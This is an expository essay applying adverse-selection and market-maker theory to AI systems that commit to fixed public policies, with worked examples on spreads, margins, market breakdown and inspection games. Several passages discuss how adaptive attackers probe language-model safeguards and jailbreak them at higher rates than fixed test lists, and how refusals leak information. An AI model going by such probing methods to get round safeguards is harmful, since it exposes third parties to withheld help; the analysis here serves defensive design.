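# Adverse selection against AI systems that commit to public policies

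## Why a fixed public policy attracts the interactions it handles worst

Adverse selection occurs when one party's dealings get worse because better-informed people choose which ones take place. Insurers have long known that people who expect to fall ill tend to be the keenest to buy health insurance. Economists have since studied the problem in used cars, lending and share trading. It also arises when an operator gives the public access to an AI system that responds in a fixed way, whether the system offers prices for houses, answers questions under safety rules or approves insurance claims. Anyone who knows which cases the system gets wrong can bring it only those cases. The operator's losses then depend heavily on the system's worst judgements, and good average performance gives little protection.

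### The order of moves

A *policy* is the rule that determines how a system responds to each possible request, offer or claim. *Commitment* means that the operator fixes the policy before the counterparties, the people on the other side, act and keeps to it when they do. The counterparties observe the policy or probe it, and those who know something useful choose where to act or stay away. The system, its operator or a third party bears the result. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits and the other responds to what it sees.

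The best-known version comes from stock exchanges. *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) describes a specialist, the dealer who stands ready to trade a particular stock. The specialist posts a bid, at which he will buy one unit, and a higher ask, at which he will sell one. An investor arrives, learns both prices, and buys, sells or leaves. The specialist can change the prices before the next investor arrives, but any trade with this one takes place at the posted prices. An investor who accepts a price may be doing so because of something the specialist does not know.

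*Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (2026) describes the same order of moves for language models. The defender first chooses a configuration, which consists of the model's instructions, filters, rate limits, and rules for access to tools and data. An attacker then sends repeated messages and revises his beliefs about that configuration after each reply. Unlike the dealer's commitment, which lasts for a single visit, the defender's can last through an attacker's whole series of attempts.

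An *informed counterparty* is someone who knows something about an interaction that the system does not, and uses it to choose when to interact. The knowledge need not be secret. Glosten and Milgrom allow that their "insiders" may just be unusually good at interpreting public information. A *benign user* is someone whose reason for interacting has nothing to do with the system's mistakes. The finance term is "liquidity trader". For example, a liquidity trader might sell shares because he has lost his job, and would sell them that day whether or not the dealer had mispriced them.

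### How public a policy is

Some operators publish their rules, or have to. Researchers who study *strategic classification*, in which people alter their details to win a favourable decision from a learned rule, usually assume that applicants know the rule exactly. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) point out in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* that openness can also help the operator, who can predict how applicants will respond and train the system accordingly. According to *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025), regulation also pushes operators towards disclosure, and newer models of this behaviour allow for people learning a rule imperfectly or from one another.

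Other policies become public through use. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attackers by whether they know everything about the system, some of it, or only the replies to their own queries. It reports that with recent techniques even the last group can fool a classifier with relatively few queries, typically under 1,000. An operator can make each reply less useful to attackers. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* shows that, in an idealised model, the wording of a refusal reveals nothing about the system's hidden settings if the system draws it from a fixed set of wordings unrelated to those settings. The attacker still learns that the request was refused and can try a similar one.

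An operator can also keep its rules secret or disclose them only in part. Hikri and Rosenfeld give the example of a firm that announces its coding interview will cover either problem-solving or algorithms, without saying which. Candidates who know only one subject must learn the other or risk failing. The firm generally does best with something between full disclosure and none. But for any given rule, widening the range of possible rules can only raise the effort a qualified applicant must make to be sure of passing. The model also assumes cautious applicants, who make an effort only when it guarantees success. That assumption doesn't fit a fraudster who can submit a thousand claims for almost nothing and needs only one to go through. Secrecy probably does little more than delay him.

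### Where the idea comes from

Akerlof (1970) argued in *The Market for "Lemons"* that a car loses so much value as soon as it leaves the showroom because owners learn whether their car is a bad one (a "lemon") and buyers cannot tell. Good and bad cars therefore sell at the same price, which owners of lemons are glad to accept and owners of good cars are not.

In Akerlof's numerical example, no car is sold at any price, although every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. The quality of the cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at 1.5 times its quality. At a price of 1, only owners of cars of quality 1 or less will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody buys. At a lower price, the owners of the better remaining cars withdraw, and the average car is again worth only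 three-quarters of the price to a buyer. Akerlof saw the same spiral in medical insurance for people over 65. As the premium rises, the people who still apply are increasingly certain that they will need treatment. In explaining its award of the economics prize, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) called the article probably the most important single contribution to its field.

A year after Akerlof, Jack Treynor published "The Only Game in Town" in the *Financial Analysts Journal* under the pseudonym Walter Bagehot. As the American Finance Association's *Jack Treynor, Modest Genius* (2017) recounts, the article argued that a dealer loses money to informed traders and must earn it back from liquidity traders through the gap between his buying and selling prices. Roşu (2022), in *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity*, quotes the central passage, in which a wider gap reduces the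 dealer's losses to informed traders and increases his gains from liquidity traders.

Akerlof's market collapses because the owners of good cars leave, while Treynor's dealer survives because liquidity traders stay and keep paying to trade. Much of what an AI operator can do about adverse selection depends on which of these groups its benign users resemble.

The person on the other side of a trade comes from the much smaller group of investors who have a reason to trade. Treynor (1981) later observed in *What Does It Take to Win the Trading Game?* that people who trade naturally assume this person is a random investor, which makes the problem easy to overlook.

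### Half the errors from 1% of the traffic

Suppose a system handles 10,000 requests, 9,900 from benign users and 100 from informed users who always find an error. If the system errs on 1% of the benign requests, those produce 99 errors and the informed users produce 100, so 1% of requests account for about half of all errors.

Suppose the operator now makes the system ten times more accurate on ordinary requests. Benign errors fall to about 10, but the 100 errors from informed requests remain as long as there are still some errors to find. Total errors drop from 199 to about 110, and informed requests now cause over 90% of them. In general, if a share *s* of requests is informed and the error rate on the rest is *e*, the informed share of errors is *s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*e*), which approaches 1 as *e* shrinks.

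The assumption that these people always find an error is a strong one. If they succeed only half the time, they cause about a third of the errors in the original case. But the example also limits them to 100 requests and treats all errors as equally costly. Someone who has found a profitable mistake will want to repeat it, and will want to repeat the most expensive one.

Accuracy therefore depends on both the system and the cases it receives. So does calibration, the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), on a method for putting error bounds around a model's predictions, warns that a guarantee that holds on average over all cases may fail on a subset selected by some rule.

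Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, studied software that searches for the cheapest design a learned safety rule will accept, such as a layout of water pipes that keeps the pressure high enough. They added a safety margin that covered the rule's error on about 90% of random designs, but on as few as 17% of the designs the software chose. This happened without anyone intending harm, because the software looked for cheap designs and some of the cheapest were ones on which the rule was too lenient.

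Thind and colleagues also prove that average coverage puts no limit on the failure rate among chosen cases. In their construction, designs have two features, *u* and *v*, each between 0 and 1, and a design is safe only if *u* + *v* is at most 1. The learned rule ignores *u* and accepts any *v* up to 1. Its error on a design equals *u*, so a margin of 0.8 covers 80% of random designs and lowers the highest accepted *v* to 0.2. All customers want *v* as high as the rule allows, and some also want *u* high. Those customers pick *u* = 1 and *v* = 0.2, which fails because the sum is 1.2. With a margin of 0.99, they pick *u* = 1 and *v* = 0.01, which also fails. The failure rate is the share of customers who want a high *u*.

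One repair is to set the margin using a sample of chosen cases instead of random ones. In the experiments of Thind and colleagues, every margin certified this way kept failures below its target. But the guarantee holds only if future customers resemble the sampled ones, and an adversary who studies the new margin and changes his choices breaks that condition.

Safety tests of language models have the same problem. Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that a measured rate of harmful answers depends on how testers elicit the answers and how they sample, as well as on the model. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a language model to give help its safeguards are meant to withhold, and an *adaptive attacker* studies a particular defence and adjusts to it. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026),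 the strongest defence let through 9.7% of attacks from a fixed list and 45.0% from adaptive attackers. Prompts that are merely new can have a similar effect. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports a filter whose accuracy fell from 91.0% on public test prompts to 33.8% on new ones, perhaps because its training data had included the public prompts.

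### Ordinary error and moral hazard

Ordinary errors occur regardless of who is asking. The 99 benign errors in the example are ordinary errors, and better accuracy reduces them in proportion. Moral hazard also differs from adverse selection. Finkelstein (2025), in *Asymmetric Information*, distinguishes these two classic insurance problems as hidden actions and hidden types, respectively. Under adverse selection, people know their own risk before they buy, whereas under moral hazard, the contract changes what they do afterwards, as when an insured driver takes less care. A borrower who applies knowing he cannot repay is a case of adverse selection, and one who applies honestly and then gambles with the money is a case of moral hazard.

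Adverse selection is not always easy to separate from moral hazard. Finkelstein mentions dental patients who put off treatment until they have bought insurance. The delay is an action, but it also leaves the insurer with more customers who need expensive work. Jailbreaks similarly involve an action, since the attacker writes the text. They are still mainly a selection problem, because the damage depends on which request reaches the system, and the attacker chooses that request before the system answers.

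### Prices, requests and claims

| What the system does | Informed counterparty | Benign user | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers a price | A trader who has seen news the price does not reflect; a homeowner who knows of a hidden defect | Someone who needs cash, or is moving to another city | The gap between the price and the true value |
| Answers a request | Someone who knows a wording that gets past the safeguards | Someone with an ordinary question | Harm from the help given, often to third parties |
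| Approves a claim or payment | A claimant who knows the claim is false | A claimant with a genuine entitlement | The money paid out |

The claims in the last row can arrive in large numbers. NIST reports that in the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face checks that several US states used for unemployment benefits. Some people wore masks and others used deepfakes.

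Economists developed dealer theory for the first row. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, traces it from human dealers to high-speed trading firms, automated trading pools and marketplaces for AI agents. In each, the party that posts the offer bears the adverse selection. These are all markets, so applying the theory to a chatbot's safeguards is an analogy that needs testing. A dealer recovers his losses from benign customers, but fees from ordinary users can't undo an injury to a stranger. Glosten and Milgrom also assume that the specialist knows the statistical pattern in which informed and uninformed traders arrive. A safeguard's operator may have no good estimate of the equivalent pattern among users, and may never find out which answers did harm. Claims fall between markets and safeguards, since the loss is at least in money.

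### Ways to respond

The dealer's basic tool is the *margin*, the amount a system charges beyond its best estimate of value. On each side of a dealer's quote, the margin is half the bid-ask spread, the gap between the prices at which he buys and sells. A chatbot charges no such margin, and its nearest equivalent is perhaps a delay or a less detailed answer.

*Refusal*, which learning theorists call abstention, means declining an interaction altogether. A *false refusal* means refusing a benign user. Refusal can be worthwhile even when it is rare. In *Robust Market Making*, Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2025) trained trading programs that could decline to quote. They found that occasional refusals improved returns or risk-adjusted returns, while some programs still quoted up to 99.9% of the time.

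Pricing uncertainty means charging more in the cases where the system's own estimate is shakier, in place of one margin for all.

*Screening* means turning away or limiting counterparties who are likely to be informed, based on signals about them or their requests. A milder form still serves them, but on worse terms. In *Optimal Quoting under Adverse Selection and Price Reading* (2025), a dealer with two groups of clients does best by widening the spread for the group likely to be informed and narrowing it for the other.

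*Repricing* means updating the policy as new information arrives. Without it, a dealer is left with a *stale quote*, a price still on offer after the information behind it is out of date. Aldridge describes how public news makes every dealer's quote stale at once, and the fastest trader trades at the old price. Repricing and margin serve different purposes. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) notes that a dealer who can foresee a drift in value can account for it by moving the middle of his quote, and needs a wider spread only if he leaves the middle where it is.

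Repricing also makes a system harder to probe. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) considers a player who looks for weaknesses in a program that keeps learning, in a game of taking stones from a pile. The player can find out whether a strategy works only by using it, and each time the program reaches a position, it becomes less likely to err there again. Against a fixed policy, the player loses only time by experimenting, and any mistake he finds will still be there the next time he plays.

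## How dealer theory sets a margin, and when no margin works

Treynor's argument explains why a dealer needs a gap between his buying and selling prices, but not how wide the gap should be. *Information Effects on the Bid-Ask Spread* (Copeland and Galai, 1983) addresses that question by treating a quote as a pair of options. An option is the right, but not the obligation, to trade at a fixed price. A dealer who offers to sell a share at 55 gives anyone the right to buy at 55, which is a call option. If he also offers to buy at 45, he gives them the right to sell at 45, which is a put option. People pay for such rights on an options exchange, but the dealer gives them away. Someone who knows the share's true value will buy if it is above 55 and sell if it is below 45.

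Copeland and Galai's dealer chooses the spread that maximises his expected revenue from liquidity traders minus his expected losses on the options he gives traders by quoting prices. An option is worth more when the share's value can move further, so the spread widens as returns become more variable. It also widens with the share's price, and narrows where trading is busier or dealers compete harder. By the same logic, an operator that promises to honour a price for a week gives away a more valuable option than a dealer whose quote lasts a second.

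### The price that leaves no regret

Glosten and Milgrom asked what prices a dealer would post if competition left him with no profit on average. In their model, the ask equals the expected value of the share given that the next customer buys, and the bid equals its expected value given that the next customer sells. When a customer buys, the dealer raises his estimate of the share's value to the price he has just received, so he has no reason to regret the trade.

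Suppose a share is worth either 0 or 100, with equal odds, and the dealer does not know which. A fraction *m* of his customers know the value. They buy if it is 100 and sell if it is 0. The rest are benign and buy or sell at random. If the share is worth 100, the next customer buys with probability *m* + (1 − *m*)/2, which is (1 + *m*)/2. If it is worth 0, only benign customers buy, and the probability is (1 − *m*)/2. Both values were equally likely beforehand, so after a purchase the probability that the share is worth 100 is (1 + *m*)/2. This gives

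ask = 50(1 + *m*) and bid = 50(1 − *m*).

With 10% of customers informed, the dealer sells at 55 and buys at 45, a margin of 5 on each side. He loses 45 to each informed buyer and earns 5 from each benign one, so he breaks even with nine benign buyers for every informed one, which is the mix he gets. If he traded at 50, his best estimate, he would lose 50 to every informed customer and earn nothing from the others.

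After one purchase, the odds that the share is worth 100 are 55 to 45. A second purchase would multiply them by 55/45 again, to about 60 to 40, so the next ask is about 59.9. A sale would return the odds to even, so the next bid is 50. Both prices have risen by about 5, so the gap between them has hardly changed.

The dealer learns slowly. With 10% of customers informed, he needs about 230 customers on average to become 99% sure of the value. With 20% informed, he needs about 57. In a similar example of their own, Glosten and Milgrom also found that doubling the informed share roughly doubles the opening spread and cuts the learning time to a quarter. The spread narrows as the information gets into the price, because there is less left to exploit. In the example with 10% informed, the spread between bid and ask has fallen from 10 to about 4 once purchases outnumber sales by ten.

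Real spreads also reflect market power and the cost of holding inventory (Biais, Glosten and Spatt, 2004, *The Microstructure of Stock Markets*). Glosten and Milgrom point out one way to tell the causes apart. If a spread only covers the dealer's costs, trade prices tend to bounce between bid and ask around an unchanged estimate. If it comes from adverse selection, each trade moves the estimate to the price just paid, so the bounce disappears.

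### When benign customers leave

The benign customers in this example will pay any price. Suppose instead that a margin of *a* drives some of them away, so that a share 1 − *a*/20 of them still trade and nobody benign is left at a margin of 20. The dealer breaks even when

*m*(50 − *a*) = (1 − *m*) *a* (1 − *a*/20).

The left side is the dealer's expected loss to informed customers per arrival, and the right side is what he expects to earn from benign ones. With 10% informed, the lowest margin that satisfies the equation is about 7.6. At that margin, 38% of benign customers have left, so informed customers make up about 15% of those who trade. The dealer needs the higher margin because he must price for the customers who trade, and a larger share of them are informed than of those who arrive.

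| Informed share of arrivals | Margin if all benign customers stay | Margin if some leave | Benign customers who still trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0 | 1.1 | 95% |
| 5% | 2.5 | 2.9 | 86% |
| 8% | 4.0 | 5.3 | 74% |
| 10% | 5.0 | 7.6 | 62% |
| 11% | 5.5 | 9.6 | 52% |
| 12% | 6.0 | None breaks even | 0% |

Trade stops once the informed share passes about 11.3%. The equation rearranges to (1 − *m*)*a*²/20 − *a* + 50*m* = 0, which has no solution when 10*m*(1 − *m*) is greater than 1. (Solutions reappear when *m* is above 88.7%, but they need margins above 20, when no benign customers remain.) At a margin of 10, half the benign customers stay and the dealer earns 5 per benign arrival, the most he can get from them. Each informed customer then costs him 40, so he needs eight benign arrivals to cover one informed arrival. A slightly higher margin lets him cover a slightly larger informed share,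 up to the 11.3% limit.

At an informed share of 11%, more than half of the benign customers still trade, but at 12% there is no market. An operator watching only the volume of business would have little warning of the collapse.

Glosten and Milgrom equate this breakdown with Akerlof's lemons problem and show that one side of a market can close while the other stays open. In their example, a share is worth either 1 or 11. If 30% of traders are insiders, there may be no ask price at which the dealer breaks even, but he can still buy because some benign owners keep selling however low the bid is.

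The market cannot close if benign demand is inelastic, meaning that benign customers trade at any price. As the dealer raises his ask, his losses to informed traders shrink towards zero and his earnings from everyone else keep growing, so at some price he must break even. In the example, he can break even with an informed share of 99% by charging a margin of 49.5. Few operators have users who would stay whatever the terms. Where users can easily switch to a rival service, the elastic case is probably the better guide.

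### Why a closed market stays closed

If 12% of customers are informed and the dealer sets his bid and ask prices so far apart that nobody trades, he learns nothing when a customer leaves, because informed and benign customers both leave. His estimate stays at 50, the informed customers keep their advantage, and the next customer sees the same prices.

Glosten and Milgrom conclude that the market stays shut until the insiders leave or the dealer learns what they know another way, such as from an earnings announcement. They describe the missing trade as a harm to later customers, who would have benefited from what it revealed. Neither the dealer nor the customer who walks away takes that harm into account. Similarly, an operator that withdraws a feature because of abuse stops the losses but also stops collecting evidence that might have helped it decide when to bring the feature back.

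The dealer can restart trade if he accepts a small expected loss. Suppose he quotes an ask of 60 and a bid of 40 despite the 12% informed share. Per arrival, he expects to lose 4.8 to informed customers and earn 4.4 from benign ones, a net loss of 0.4. If the first customer buys, his estimate rises to about 60.7. Because he is now less uncertain, he can break even with an ask of about 70, provided that benign customers respond to the new margin as they did to the old one. He still cannot offer a break-even bid until he has learned more.

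A competitive dealer has little reason to trade at a loss, because rivals also see the trade and can undercut him afterwards without having borne the loss. Glosten and Milgrom argue that everyone in their example could be better off if the dealer had to lose on some trades and could recoup the money on others. One arrangement they suggest is to give him some monopoly power and limit his spread. *Insider Trading, Liquidity, and the Role of the Monopolist Specialist* (Glosten 1989) develops this idea. Competing dealers expect zero profit on every trade, but a monopolist can offset losses on some trades with profits on others, which keeps the market more liquid when informed trading is extensive. The monopolist still wants to make money, so the argument is strongest where competition would have shut or nearly shut the market.

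Some exchanges and companies arrange the subsidy by contract. *Market Making Obligations and Firm Value* explains that a dealer who agrees to supply extra liquidity in an otherwise competitive market will lose money on trading, so someone must compensate him. On the Stockholm exchange, such contracts typically capped the spread below its average from before the dealers were appointed.

Operators of prediction markets, in which people trade on the outcomes of events, go further and budget for a loss. Many use a formula called the logarithmic market scoring rule, which raises the price as traders buy. *Comparing Prediction Market Structures, With an Application to Market Making* (Brahma, Das and Magdon-Ismail, 2010) describes how it works. For a contract that pays 1 if an event happens, the price starts at 0.50, and the operator can never lose more than *b* ln 2, where *b* is a number it chooses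 in advance. With *b* = 100, traders who buy 100 contracts pay about 62, so the operator loses about 38 if the event happens. However much they buy, it can't lose more than about 69. A larger *b* makes trading cheaper at the start but raises the possible loss. Automated cryptocurrency trading pools also set prices by formula.

### Charging for uncertainty

A dealer who is indifferent to risk needs a margin only to cover his losses to customers who know something about the share's value that he does not. If nobody knows whether the share is worth 0 or 100, and the two are equally likely, he can trade at 50 all day and break even on average despite his uncertainty.

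In the example, the margin depends on how accurate the informed customers are. If they are right with probability *q* instead of always, and benign customers stay, the break-even margin becomes 50*m*(2*q* − 1). With 10% informed, it falls from 5 to 2.5 when *q* is 75%, and to zero when *q* is 50%, because the informed customers are then guessing. Halving the range of possible values also halves the margin. An operator that wants to price uncertainty therefore needs to know both how uncertain its model's estimates are and how much of that uncertainty its customers can resolve. For example, a valuation model's estimates may be equally uncertain for a house with an unusual design and a house whose owner has noticed damp, but only the second owner is sure to have information that the model lacks.

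Glosten and Milgrom prove more generally that the ask rises and the bid falls when insiders have better information, when there are more of them relative to benign customers, or when benign customers are more willing to leave. They warn that this holds only for a given moment and history of trade. More insiders widen the spread just after they learn something, but their trades also reveal it faster, so later spreads may be narrower.

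Ochedzan and Antulov-Fantulin (2026), in *The Impact of Market Informedness on Market Makers' Profitability*, trained several dealers together in a simulated market and varied the share of informed trading. Informed orders hurt dealers most when the market as a whole was poorly informed. As the informed share rose, dealers' profits tended to rise too, though unevenly, apparently because prices tracked the true value more closely. This benefit depends on dealers being able to update their quotes, so an operator with a fixed price would bear the losses from informed trades and gain nothing from the information they reveal.

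A dealer who knows the direction of his error can move the centre of his quote instead of widening the spread. After the first purchase in the example, the dealer adjusted almost entirely by moving the centre.

Oberle, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Spreads Don't Price a Rival Market Maker's Information*, simulated how dealers respond when a competitor becomes better informed. The competitor avoids the worst trades and may leave them to the other dealers. This adverse selection gives the other dealers a reason to widen their spreads, but on average they did not do so in any configuration. Instead, they moved the centres of their quotes and managed their inventories.

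Oberle and colleagues also measured how much widening would have helped. Against a perfectly informed rival, a constant quote tuned to a poorly informed rival earned 24.2 units less than the policy the dealers learned. Widening the quote defensively reduced the shortfall only to 18.2, while following the direction of the rival's quotes reduced it to 4.5.

These results do not contradict Glosten and Milgrom, because the informed party here is a competing dealer who never trades against the others' quotes, and the total amount of harmful trading is fixed. The other dealers can also see the informed dealer's quotes and use them to judge which way to adjust their own. Oberle and colleagues note that an earlier model by Calcagno and Lovo, in which the dealer with the best price wins the whole order, does predict more cautious quotes. But the experiment suggests that an operator with any clue about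 the direction of its error should correct its estimate before adding a margin.

### Large trades at worse prices

Someone who knows a price is wrong wants to trade as much as possible at that price. In *Price, Trade Size, and Information in Securities Markets*, Easley and O'Hara (1987) used this to explain why large blocks of shares trade at worse prices than small lots. In their model, benign customers want either a small or a large quantity for their own reasons, and informed customers choose the quantity that earns them the most.

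In the earlier example, the share is worth 0 or 100 and 10% of trades are informed. If a fifth of benign buyers want the large quantity and every informed buyer also chooses it, informed buyers make up about 36% of large buyers. The dealer then charges about 67.9 for a large purchase. He can sell small quantities at 50, with no margin, because none of the buyers who want them are informed.

The dealer can quote small trades without a margin only while informed customers prefer large ones. These customers make 32.1 per share on a large trade and would make 50 per share on a small one, so they keep to large trades if those are at least 1.56 times the size of small ones. If the sizes are closer, some informed customers switch to small trades and the dealer needs a margin on both, though large trades still get the worse price.

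In this model, a limit on trade size caps the loss on any one trade, which helps when the dealer may have misjudged the risk. But it can also push informed customers into small trades, where he can no longer distinguish them by size and benign customers must help cover his losses to them. The limit also works poorly if people can split a large order into many small ones. Easley and O'Hara assume that benign customers have reasons not to split orders, such as the cost of each transaction, but a program that submits requests automatically may face almost no such cost.

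Their dealer is also unsure whether there is any news. A block trade makes the dealer think news is more likely, and the trades that follow can make the dealer think it less likely, which explains why prices often recover partly after a block. The order of trades therefore carries information that total volume does not. A burst of one-sided requests should get a different response from the same number of requests spread over a month.

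A dealer's price can depend on which trades a customer combines as well as on their size. Curry, Fan and Parkes (2024) explain in *Optimal Automated Market Makers* that a profit-seeking dealer in a single good can do no better than a bid-ask spread under reasonable models of adverse selection. The spread's width depends on how severe the adverse selection is, and customers whose valuations fall inside it don't trade. For a dealer in two goods, they find that better prices for combined trades can raise profits by up to 11.4%. In one of their examples, a customer can buy one good for 0.83 or sell the other for 0.17. Making both trades separately would cost a net amount of about 0.67, but making them together costs only about 0.43.

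### Dealers who must learn whom they face

All of these prices depend on inputs such as the informed share. A newly deployed system has to estimate that share from its trades, but its own prices affect how many trades it gets and what kind.

Brahma and colleagues built a dealer program that maintains a probability distribution over the true value, updates it after each customer, and sets a wider spread when the distribution is wider. Earlier programs of this kind narrowed their distributions too much during long calm periods. They then treated a real change in value as noise, and their recovery time grew exponentially with the length of the calm. To avoid this, the new program keeps checking whether recent trades would be more likely under a wider distribution. If so, it quickly widens both the distribution and the spread.

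The remedy sometimes gives a false alarm when a chance run of trades looks like a change in value. A spread that is too wide also slows learning, because few people trade and the program gets little evidence. In live trading with people, the program generally lost less than the logarithmic rule while offering similar liquidity. But its losses had no upper limit, and Brahma and colleagues describe extremely adversarial situations in which it would do worse.

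*Market Making without Regret* (Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues, 2024) studies what a learning dealer can guarantee when he starts with no knowledge of prices or customers. In each round he posts a bid and an ask, sees whether the customer buys, sells or leaves, and then learns the market price at which he can unload the share. His regret is the total profit he would have made with the best fixed pair of prices, chosen with hindsight, minus the total profit he made. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds *T*, the average shortfall per round approaches zero.

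Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that regret can grow as slowly as *T* to the power 2/3 under either of two conditions. The first is that customers' valuations are spread smoothly, with no clusters at particular prices. The second, which describes benign customers, is that the rounds are independent draws from one distribution and a customer's valuation is unrelated to the market price that follows. If neither condition holds, learning is impossible in general. When valuations can cluster, a tiny change in the quote may change who trades, and if those customers also know where the price is going, the dealer may never find a profitable quote. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues take this contrast as support for practitioners' belief that uninformed traders are good for a dealer.

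*Optimal Regret for Online Market Making with Limit Order Book* (Vischi, Stradi and Marchesi, 2026) considers a dealer who also sees the valuation of any customer who does not trade, as he might when that customer leaves their own offer in the market. If valuations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, regret grows only with the square root of *T*, apart from logarithmic factors, even when an adversary chooses the market prices. Ignoring those factors and constants, regret over a million rounds is 1,000, compared with 10,000 at the earlier rate. But if an adversary chooses both the prices and the valuations, regret grows in proportion to *T*, even when the dealer learns everything at the end of each round.

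That impossibility result means that a dealer cannot guarantee a profit close to that of the best fixed prices. He can always avoid a loss by posting prices that nobody will accept. Both papers also assume that he learns the market price after every round, so an operator that never finds out whether it paid a false claim has less information than the dealer they describe.

Learning programs that do adapt may settle on the wrong margin. Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, let two dealer programs compete for a million customers in a version of Glosten and Milgrom's market, and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the profit from each possible price, usually chooses the price with the highest estimate, and sometimes tries another at random. They charged more when there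 was adverse selection, as they should, but settled well above the break-even price. Undercutting the other dealer was profitable on average, but any single attempt could fail by chance, and the programs experimented less over time.

The programs also responded unevenly to changes in adverse selection. When Colliard and colleagues made it worse after training, profits at the usual price fell and the programs switched to a higher one. When the researchers made it milder, profits at the usual price rose, so the programs stayed with it. A system like this could keep charging benign customers a high price after the threat that justified it had passed.

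Some researchers instead prepare the dealer in advance for adverse conditions. In *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Spooner and Savani (2020) trained a dealer program by trial and error against an adversary that profited from its losses. The adversary controlled, within fixed ranges, the drift of the price, how often orders arrived and how much wider quotes deterred customers. In tests under ordinary conditions, this dealer earned 65.1 on average, against 67.0 for one trained without an adversary, but the standard deviation of its profits was 6.7 instead of 12.0. The two dealers' average spreads were almost the same.

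Most of the benefit came from the adversary's control of the price drift. Training against an adversary that controlled only the arrival rate, or only customers' sensitivity to the quote, produced dealers no better than ordinary training did. Adversarial training seems to help when the simulated opponent can cause the losses that matter. A real opponent, however, may go outside the ranges the designers chose. Later work has made the setting more realistic. Wang and colleagues added the option to refuse, and *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact* (2026) added orders that arrive in clusters and trades that move the price.

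### Where an AI system may break the assumptions

The break-even margin is sensitive to the informed share. In the example with departing benign customers, a dealer who believes that 5% are informed charges 2.9. If the true share is 10%, he loses about 2.5 per arrival. An AI operator may have to guess the share, and the policy itself may raise it, because news of a profitable mistake in the policy attracts people who want to exploit it.

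The worked example also assumes that each customer trades only once. In that case, a dealer who never moved his prices from 55 and 45 would break even on average if one arrival in ten were informed. But an informed customer who finds the same price still on offer has good reason to trade again. If each informed customer trades ten times and each benign one trades once, informed customers account for 53% of trades, and the margin must rise from 5 to about 26 even if no benign customer leaves. If benign customers do leave, an informed share of 5% closes the market once each informed customer trades two and a half times.

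In *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, Kyle (1985) studied an informed trader who trades repeatedly. The trader considers how each trade will affect the prices he gets later, and he hides his trades among those of uninformed traders. Dealers cannot identify him, but they still break even on average because they adjust the price to the total flow of orders. A system gives up that protection if it commits to a fixed policy or treats every request as though it came from a new customer.

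Finally, the share in the example is always worth between 0 and 100, so the dealer can lose at most 50 on a trade at his estimate. An AI system's losses may have no such limit, and no fee can make up for some harms. Even when the losses are only money, a larger worst case means that fewer informed customers are enough to stop trade. If benign customers leave as before but the true value can lie 5,000 from the estimate instead of 50, trade stops when about one customer in a thousand is informed.

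## What game theory says about committing first

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who must announce "rock" in advance loses to any opponent who hears her. But if she announces that she will choose among the three options at random, with equal probability, she loses nothing by it, because every reply does equally well against her. Committing first is therefore not always a disadvantage, and in some games it helps.

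In a small example from *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016), the leader chooses Up or Down, and the follower chooses Left or Right. Each cell shows the leader's payoff, then the follower's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the leader and follower choose at the same time, the leader does better with Up whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and chooses Left, so each gets 1. If the leader can commit to Down, the follower chooses Right and she gets 2. She can do even better by committing to choose Down 51% of the time and Up otherwise. He still prefers Right, and she gets 2.49 on average. But just saying that she will choose Down achieves nothing, because he knows she would gain 1 by switching to Up.

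Conitzer explains why a leader who can randomise never loses by committing, provided she chooses the best commitment. She could always commit to her strategy from an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, where neither side gains by changing its choice alone, and the follower's equilibrium choices would still be best replies. This assumes that he sees the commitment, that she cannot go back on it, and that when he is indifferent he picks the reply she prefers (or that she can make him prefer it by changing her commitment slightly). In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, the best random commitment neither helps nor hurts her.

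The follower may also see the commitment imperfectly. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) describes Bagwell's early argument that noisy observation casts doubt on the value of committing to a single action. Later work found that leaders who commit to a random mixture of actions keep their advantage.

### A promise to inspect

Suppose a false claim earns a claimant 100 if it gets through and costs him 400 if an inspector catches it. If the inspector checks a share *p* of claims at random, a false claim earns 100(1 − *p*) − 400*p* on average, or 100 − 500*p*. That average is zero when *p* is 20%, so a promise to inspect slightly more than 20% of claims deters anyone who cares only about the average result.

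Suppose also that each inspection costs the inspector 10 and each false claim he misses costs him 100. If his promise deters all false claims, he spends about 2 per claim on inspections and loses nothing to fraud. But he then finds only honest claims, so he would save money by no longer inspecting, and claimants who expect him to stop will cheat.

*Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) shows that a standard inspection game without commitment has only one equilibrium, in which both sides randomise. In this example, the inspector checks 20% of claims and 10% of claims are false. An inspection then saves 10 on average, exactly what it costs, so he has no reason to inspect more or less. He loses 10 per claim, compared with 2 for the committed inspector, who checks claims at almost the same rate. Commitment saves 8 per claim because it removes the fraud.

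*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) traces this idea of "inspector leadership" to Maschler. It finds that leadership also helps an inspector who has only a few visits to spread over a longer period, even though the other side can count the visits already made.

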